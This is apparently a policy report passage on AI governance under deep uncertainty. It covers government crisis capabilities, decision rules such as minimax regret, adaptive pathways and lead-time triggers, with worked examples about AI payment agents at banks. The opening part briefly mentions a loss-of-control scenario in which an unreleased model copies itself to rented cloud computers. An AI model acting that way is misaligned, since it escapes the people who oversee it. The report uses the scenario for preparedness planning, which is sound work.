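- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it?
- **Effectiveness:** from negligible (1) to changing the course of the crisis (3).
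- **Externalities:** from a cost in money and effort alone (1) to severe or lasting harm to other people (3).

Raters start from the earliest point in the story at which a government would know it should act and could still reach its target. In one example, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. A rater might judge that cutting off the computing power is applicable and necessary, with an effectiveness of 3. The cutoff might not be deployable, because officials would need a legal power they do not have. Externalities might score 2, since hospitals and shops could also lose their cloud services.

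A government can then apply a decision rule that reflects its priorities. The researchers calculate the share of scenarios in which each capability meets that rule.

| Rule | Condition | Would the cloud example count? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | Yes |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | Yes |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | No |
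| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst case | Load-bearing, in a scenario that threatens human existence | Only if the scenario is that severe |

In the pilot, the researchers judged that a government usually could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biology (38 per cent) and cyber-attacks (36 per cent), where existing institutions could handle part of the response.

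Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. From this, Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government might be able to start preparing before it agrees on its attitude to risk. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system was decisive in 32 per cent, the highest share. The capabilities needed only in existential scenarios were all forms of containment.

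In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were rated both necessary and at least partly effective. If those ratings are right, a government with 11 of the 12 may still be unable to respond. But in a scenario about winning a race to AGI, none of the 13 was rated necessary. This may mean that the list is incomplete, or that an emergency response is the wrong approach.

Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. A full assessment would cover 1,820 pairs of capabilities and scenarios, each needing several raters. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, so each country would have to check separately what its own officials can do. Although the method uses no probabilities, the choice of scenarios gives some dangers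 more weight than others.

The agreement between the rules is also less surprising because they overlap. All five require some effectiveness. "Decisive only" and "do no harm" are stricter versions of "no-regret", and "worst case" is a stricter version of "load-bearing", so the five rules amount to variations on two. A broad capability such as mobilising institutions will also be useful in almost any crisis. A better test of the claim would use rules that conflict, for instance by setting a fixed budget and a cost for each capability.

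Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check their contacts with AI laboratories, suppliers and foreign regulators. These two recommendations hardly depend on the ratings, because both are cheap and a government that skipped them would lose time in almost any emergency.

### Finding where written rules stop working

Officials have to know who holds a power and when it applies before they can use it. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tests written rules by raising an AI system's autonomy in steps until the rules no longer produce a clear decision.

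The study covers 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia. Its 15 scenarios form five groups, each with three levels. At the lowest, *augmentation*, a person stays in control. At *delegation*, the AI carries out a limited task that a person sets and reviews. At *autonomous substitution*, it acts with little supervision. In one group, for example, AI first helps a student follow a lecture, then attends class on the student's behalf, and finally represents the student in an appeal.

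Poudyal checked whether each university's documents recognise the activity in each scenario, give someone authority over it, agree with one another, set out a procedure, protect the people affected, and provide for updates. A strong result on one check cannot make up for a critical gap in another, because a university with excellent principles still needs somebody who can make the decision.

| Level of AI autonomy | Cases with a clear route to a decision |
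|---|---|
| Augmentation | 16 of 25 |
| Delegation | 4 of 25 |
| Autonomous substitution | 0 of 25 |

All four successes at the level of delegation concerned student assessment, where universities already had detailed rules about who had done the work. The documents never directly contradicted one another. The most common problem, in 50 of the 75 cases, was that the documents named a responsible person or office without giving adequate criteria or a procedure for deciding.

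The figures may exaggerate how unprepared the universities are. Poudyal alone designed the scenarios, coded every case and audited the results. The study covers only public documents, so it could miss internal procedures and sensible improvisation by staff. Its strict standard also makes failure likely for activities that hardly exist yet. The study gives good evidence that the public rules depend on having a human in charge, but it does not show that a university would mishandle a real case.

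A bank supervisor could run the same test on its rules for payment agents. At the lowest level, an agent prepares payments and an employee approves each one. At the next, it sends payments below a fixed limit and an employee reviews them at the end of the day. At the highest, it changes its own limits and negotiates with other firms' agents. For each level, two people who did not write the rules would separately look for the provision on who may stop the agent and on what grounds. The rules need rewriting from the lowest level at which either person finds no provision or their answers differ.

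## Turning results into decisions and triggers

After testing, a supervisor may have a list of weaknesses and several possible responses, but no agreed probabilities for choosing between them. Decision rules can help, but they can lead to different choices from the same figures because they rest on different assumptions.

### Four rules and one table

Suppose a supervisor must decide how far to prepare for failures of the AI agents that handle banks' payments. It can wait, prepare in stages or prepare fully at once. The costs below are invented. They are in £m and include the preparations and the damage that still occurs.

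| | Slow progress | Steady | Rapid | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 | 46.7 | 100 | 70 |
| Staged preparation | 10 | 15 | 45 | 23.3 | 45 | 15 |
| Full preparation | 30 | 25 | 30 | 28.3 | 30 | 30 |

The supervisor finds each option's *expected cost* by multiplying its cost in each future by the probability of that future and adding the results. If the three futures are equally likely, staged preparation has the lowest expected cost. Waiting has the lowest only if slow progress is very likely (above 80 per cent, if the other two futures are equally likely). Rough probabilities may be enough, because staged preparation has the lowest expected cost whenever slow progress is less than 70 per cent likely and rapid progress is less than 40 per cent likely.

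Choosing the option with the *lowest worst case* requires no probabilities and leads to full preparation, which never costs more than 30. But a disaster that has little to do with the decision can distort the result. If a war would cost 290 after waiting and 300 after either kind of preparation, a supervisor following this rule would wait.

*Minimax regret* avoids that problem because it compares options only within the same future. Under rapid progress the best option costs 30, so staged preparation, at 45, has a regret of 15. The largest regret in any future is 15 for staged preparation, 30 for full preparation and 70 for waiting, so the rule selects staged preparation. Adding the war would not change the choice, because preparing would cost only 10 more than waiting in that future. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) compared the two rules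 on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios. Average costs were about 4 per cent lower under minimax regret.

A supervisor who is *satisficing* sets a standard and picks the option that meets it in the most futures. If the standard is a cost of no more than 35, full preparation meets it in all three futures, staged preparation in two and waiting in one. If the limit is lowered to 20, staged preparation meets it in two futures and full preparation in none. Because the choice depends on the standard, satisficing is most useful when one already exists, such as a minimum capital ratio or a limit on how long payments may stop.

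Trying several decision rules is a sensible check, but some of the rules are closely related. A climate policy study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), ranked policies by largest regret and by average regret. The results were similar up to 2050, but according to the study, satisficing measures might rank the policies differently. Minimising average regret is mathematically the same as minimising expected cost with equal probabilities, so a supervisor who adopts that rule is implicitly treating the scenarios as equally likely.

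### Adding a fourth future

Now suppose a colleague proposes a fourth future, in which progress is abrupt. Waiting would cost 200, staged preparation 120 and full preparation 60. The regrets become:

| | Slow | Steady | Rapid | Abrupt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 25 | 70 | 140 | 140 |
| Staged preparation | 10 | 0 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Full preparation | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

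A supervisor using minimax regret would now choose full preparation, although nobody has said how likely abrupt progress is. A supervisor who used expected cost, and thought the other three futures equally likely, would switch from staged to full preparation only if abrupt progress had a probability of at least 8 per cent. Adding the scenario therefore had the same effect on the decision as giving it a probability of at least 8 per cent.

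The main objection to choosing without probabilities is that the choice of scenarios shapes the decision as probabilities would have, and readers may not notice. Anderson and Zachary show that when planners are choosing a single quantity, such as how much capacity to buy, two scenarios are usually enough to determine the minimax answer, however many others are in the set.

Their example is a 2015 report on how much electricity generating capacity Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20. Its planners considered five main scenarios and 14 variations, and used minimax regret to recommend 47.8 gigawatts. The two most extreme variations alone determined that figure, so changing the other 17 scenarios would have made no difference unless one of them had become more extreme than those two. In 2021 a government-appointed expert panel was still concerned about how extreme the deciding scenarios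 were.

Adding an option can also change which option is preferred, even if nobody would choose the new one. In the original table with three futures, suppose a supplier offers an emergency service that would cost 150 under slow progress, 100 under steady progress and only 5 under rapid progress. The lowest possible cost under rapid progress falls from 30 to 5, which raises the largest regret of staged preparation to 40. Full preparation's largest regret stays at 30, so it becomes the preferred option. A company that sold the equipment for full preparation would have a reason to arrange such an offer. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which makes such manipulation harder.

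### How well the replies work

One reply is that the choice of scenarios may change policies' robustness scores more than their ranking. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing pollution policies for an imaginary town that pollutes a lake. Using different sets of scenarios strongly affected each policy's score but had relatively little effect on how the policies ranked.

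However, all their sets came from the same fixed ranges, and the abrupt future in the example lies outside the original range. McPhail and colleagues also describe an airport study in which a fixed plan did better when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and an adaptive plan did better when the range was wide. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* reports that, for a reservoir in Tanzania, the designs that were robust under one group of climate scenarios differed in important ways from those that were robust under another. The lake result therefore offers some reassurance about which points planners pick within an agreed range, but very little about where the range should end.

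Another reply is that people outside the supervisor can dispute a published list of scenarios more easily than an official's private probabilities. This is an advantage for a public authority that firms may accuse of bias. But the list can look more neutral than it is, because the mix of scenarios acts as a weighting, as in the government pilot by Mengesha and colleagues.

Anderson and Zachary propose the most useful reply, a compromise in which planners state rough comparisons between probabilities, then choose the option with the lowest expected regret in the worst case that fits those comparisons. In the example with four futures, staged preparation is again the best choice if the supervisor judges that abrupt progress is less than half as likely as rapid progress. Many officials who would refuse to give a percentage could make that comparison.

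A supervisor can also report the probability at which its choice would change. If that threshold is 8 per cent, experts who put the probability of abrupt progress at 1 and 5 per cent can agree on staged preparation, because both estimates are below it. If their estimates are 2 and 20 per cent, they cannot agree, and it makes more sense to look for a better option than to argue about the odds.

### Robust decision making as a cycle

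Lempert and colleagues, whose definition of deep uncertainty appears at the start, helped to develop a method for finding such options. *Robust decision making* is a cycle:

1. The parties agree on goals, possible plans and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts test a plan in many futures.
3. They use scenario discovery to find the conditions under which it fails.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, or add a new one.
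5. They test again, until the parties accept the weaknesses that remain.

In the example, staged preparation fails under abrupt progress. Suppose this is because nobody can limit what the agents do until new rules are in force. The supervisor could add an emergency power to cap agents' payments. This raises the plan's costs to 14 under slow progress and 19 under steady progress, but lowers them to 40 under rapid and 70 under abrupt progress. The plan's largest regret falls to 14. If the other three futures are equally likely, the amended plan also has the lowest expected cost when the probability of abrupt progress is between 2 and 29 per cent. The experts who put that probability at 2 and 20 per cent can therefore support the same plan.

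The US Bureau of Reclamation, which operates the large dams on the Colorado River, used methods from this family to plan for the years after 2026. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that ordinary risk analysis calculates the share of simulated futures in which, for example, Lake Powell falls below 3,490 feet, the minimum level for generating power. But that share is a good estimate of the probability only if the simulated futures are a fair sample of what could happen.

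In January 2026 the Bureau published a draft that compared five alternatives by how often the reservoirs stayed above set levels across hundreds of futures, according to ENR's *Reclamation Draft EIS Maps Post-2026 Operations for Colorado River Dams*. This is satisficing on a large scale. Some experts made the familiar objection, reported in Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*, that the flow estimates did not allow for the water shortages that climate change would bring. By the summer the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) expected the lowest snowpack on record. This made the critics' concern harder to dismiss, although one dry year does not prove that the range of futures was too narrow.

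The seven states that share the Colorado River could not agree on a plan. On 21 August the Department of the Interior imposed a framework that runs to 2036 and sets outer limits, within which officials will write detailed rules for two years at a time. For 2027 and 2028, officials must manage water releases to keep Lake Powell at 3,510 feet or higher, and Arizona, California and Nevada must together use a sixth less than their normal allocation (National Law Review, *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*, 2026). Nevada sued three days after the framework was imposed, arguing among other things that the department had not considered a reasonable range of alternatives.

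The analysis helped the government make a decision but did not produce agreement. AI supervisors could face the same problem, because testing plans in more futures cannot settle who should bear the burden. It is too early to say whether the rules the government chose will work.

### Adaptive pathways and expiry conditions

Full preparation is expensive partly because the supervisor has to pay for everything at once. An *adaptive pathway* spreads the spending over time. It is a planned sequence of actions, each with a condition that marks when it is no longer adequate. Planners start with an action that is adequate for now and prepare the next one before that condition is met.

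The Environment Agency's plan to protect London from tidal floods, Thames Estuary 2100, works this way. The expiry condition for the current defences depends on how often the Thames Barrier closes. The Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that if the barrier closes too often, engineers cannot maintain it properly and it becomes less reliable. The next action is to raise the river walls upstream so that the barrier can stay open during higher tides. Later, the Agency has to choose one of seven options for the end of the century, a choice that includes whether to replace the barrier.

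The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the results of the first full review. The Agency brought forward the deadline for adapting the upstream defences by 15 years, to 2050, and the decision on the barrier from 2050 to 2040. It kept every option for the barrier open.

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (London Climate Change Partnership, 2023) reports that sea level had risen about as fast as the original plan expected, so there was no reason to change the date for replacing the Thames Barrier. But the barrier was closing more often, which suggested that the upstream walls might need raising sooner. A plan that monitored only sea level could have missed this.

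The review is good evidence that a public body can change its timetable in response to monitoring, but not yet that the work will happen on time. IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* put the cost of the whole plan at £16 billion and reported that not all the money was in place.

A pathway for banks' payments could look like this:

| Fallback if the AI provider fails | Condition that ends its usefulness | Next action, and time needed |
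|---|---|---|
| Staff process payments by hand | Agents handle over 70% of payments and the bank has fewer than 90 trained staff | Connect a second provider: 18 months |
| The bank switches to a second provider | Both providers rely on the same model or data centre, or most banks have chosen the same second provider | Build a simple system that the bank runs itself: 2 years |
| The bank runs its own basic system | The system can no longer handle the number of urgent payments | Cap the share of payments that agents may handle: 6 months |

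The first condition comes from the invented search for failures described earlier. If agents' share of payments grows by 10 percentage points a year, it will grow by 15 points while the bank connects a second provider, so that work has to begin when the share reaches 55 per cent.

### Setting a trigger by lead time

A signpost is an indicator that the supervisor monitors, and a trigger is the value at which it begins a prepared action. If it waits until the indicator reaches the dangerous level, the response will arrive too late. For a measure that doubles at a steady rate:

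*trigger = critical level × 2^(−response time ÷ doubling time)*

If the measure doubles every 4 months and the response takes 12, the measure will double three times before the response is ready. The trigger must therefore be one eighth of the critical level. If the measure doubles every 7 months, the trigger can be about 30 per cent of the critical level.

| Time the response takes | Trigger if the measure doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months |
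|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% of the critical level | 74% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 9% |

Suppose a supervisor decides that banks need new controls before AI systems reach a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, on METR's measure. If the controls take a year, the trigger is 21 hours at the faster rate or 51 at the slower one. If they take two years, the trigger is 2.6 or 15.5 hours. METR's May 2026 estimate of 16 hours or more is already above both of the two-year triggers, so a supervisor who needs two years should start now.

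The response time has to include the delay before anyone notices that the measure has reached the trigger. If the measure doubles every 4 months, checking it once a year instead of continuously could lower the safe trigger from one eighth of the critical level to one sixty-fourth. Checking every five years suits the Thames because the sea rises slowly, but Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments would be too slow for fast AI progress.

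The assumed growth rate may also be wrong. If the supervisor assumes a doubling time of 7 months and the true figure is 4, the measure will go from the trigger to the critical level in about 7 months, which is 5 months before the response is ready. If the supervisor assumes 4 months and the true figure is 7, the response will be ready 9 months early. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and skilled forecasters systematically underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which is some reason to lean towards the faster rate.

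### False alarms and unreliable measures

Early triggers cause more false alarms. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance before each doubling that progress stops for good. A trigger at one eighth of the critical level will give a false alarm 27 per cent of the time. A trigger at one half will give a false alarm only 10 per cent of the time, but it leaves 4 months to respond if the measure doubles every 4 months.

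A supervisor can avoid much of this conflict by splitting the response into stages. At one eighth of the critical level, it could draft the rules and ask banks to negotiate fallback contracts. Little would be lost if progress then stopped. At half the critical level, it could require banks to sign the contracts.

Using two indicators can also help. Suppose each gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time and misses a real danger 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the supervisor acts only when both reach their triggers, false alarms fall to 4 per cent but missed dangers rise to 19 per cent. If it acts when either does, false alarms rise to 36 per cent and missed dangers fall to 1 per cent. So either indicator should be enough to start a light measure, and both should be required for a burdensome one. The benefit is smaller if the indicators tend to be wrong together,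 as two tests by the same developer might be.

Some measures stop working before they reach the trigger. Leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. If a trigger is set at 21 hours and METR's tasks cannot reliably measure more than 16, the indicator cannot show whether the trigger has been reached. The supervisor should decide in advance to treat the loss of a measure as reaching the trigger, at least for the less burdensome steps, and should arrange a replacement before the old measure fails.

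Firms may also manipulate a measure once it has consequences. A developer could train its model on tasks like those in the test, though keeping the test questions secret makes this harder. A bank close to the 55 per cent trigger could have an employee approve agents' payments in batches of a thousand and report them as processed by people. To check for this, the supervisor could switch off the agents for an afternoon in a drill and count how many payments the staff can process.

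### RAND's advice on reassessment triggers

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers tied to observable developments. Their two examples are AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research. But they also warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated tests that were supposed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these events.

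The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger requires officials to reconsider their plans but leaves the response open, which is reasonable when nobody can foresee the circumstances. But officials may then hold a meeting, commission another study and change nothing. Mengesha and colleagues add that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can prevent any action.

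RAND's examples are also too vague to use as they stand. The first does not specify how often the AI must succeed or who chooses the projects. The second requires an agreed way to measure the share of research that AI has automated, and only the developers have the data. Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research uses the company's own definition of the term, so it does not show how close the industry is to 50 per cent. Both triggers may also come too late for a supervisor whose procedure takes two years, because Sarma and colleagues chose them as signs that longer timelines need revision.

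Their advice to match triggers to the type of policy is better. Security measures should depend on what AI can do, even before a product is on sale, whereas help for displaced workers can depend on observed job losses and wages. They recognise that job losses could be sudden and that the systems for helping people take years to build, so that work has to begin before the trigger is met.

A stronger version of RAND's approach would make the prepared action the default. The supervisor would name the person who decides whether an indicator has reached its trigger, and that person would have 30 days to start the action or publish reasons for not doing so. Officials could still respond to unexpected circumstances, but they could no longer quietly ignore the trigger. The rule on Lake Powell's level goes further by binding officials in advance, which is easier when the indicator is as simple to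 measure as the height of a lake.

### Acting without raising capital

Exploratory results rarely justify a higher capital requirement, but a supervisor can use them in other ways, mostly to speed up a later response.

**Data requests** need the least evidence, since an important gap in the results is reason enough to ask. The cost table allows a rough estimate of their value. If slow, steady and rapid progress are equally likely, staged preparation costs £23.3m on average. A supervisor who knew which would happen could always pick the best option and pay £15m on average, so perfect information would be worth up to £8.3m. No data request can provide perfect information, but one that costs £0.5m needs to provide only a small part of that value to be worthwhile.

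Contingency plans should state the trigger, the action and who can order it. An exploratory exercise can supply the conditions for rehearsing them. Suppose a bank's AI agents normally process 40,000 payments a day, and its 60 trained staff can each process 200. If the agents stop, the backlog grows by 28,000 payments a day. The bank can decide now to process wages and benefits first, rather than leave the choice to whoever is on duty.

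**Limits on concentration** cost banks more, so a supervisor needs stronger evidence to impose them. The invented bank lost £1.2bn on £5bn of data-centre lending when AI disappointed investors. With a ceiling of £3bn, it would have lost £0.72bn. The supervisor can see that one group of borrowers could cause a large loss without knowing how likely that disappointment is. It could apply the ceiling only to new loans, so that banks do not have to sell existing ones quickly. It could also count companies that depend on the same circular financing as one group.

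Legal powers usually take the longest to put in place, which is the best reason to prepare them early. If it takes two years to pass a law, consult on a rule and bring it into force, the trigger for an indicator that doubles every four months has to be set at 1.6 per cent of the critical level. If parliament has already granted the power and the supervisor has already consulted on the wording, activation might take three months, and the trigger can rise to 59 per cent. The supervisor can then wait for much better evidence before it acts. The law could limit misuse by requiring the supervisor to publish its evidence that the indicator has reached the trigger, and by ending the measure after six months unless parliament renews it.
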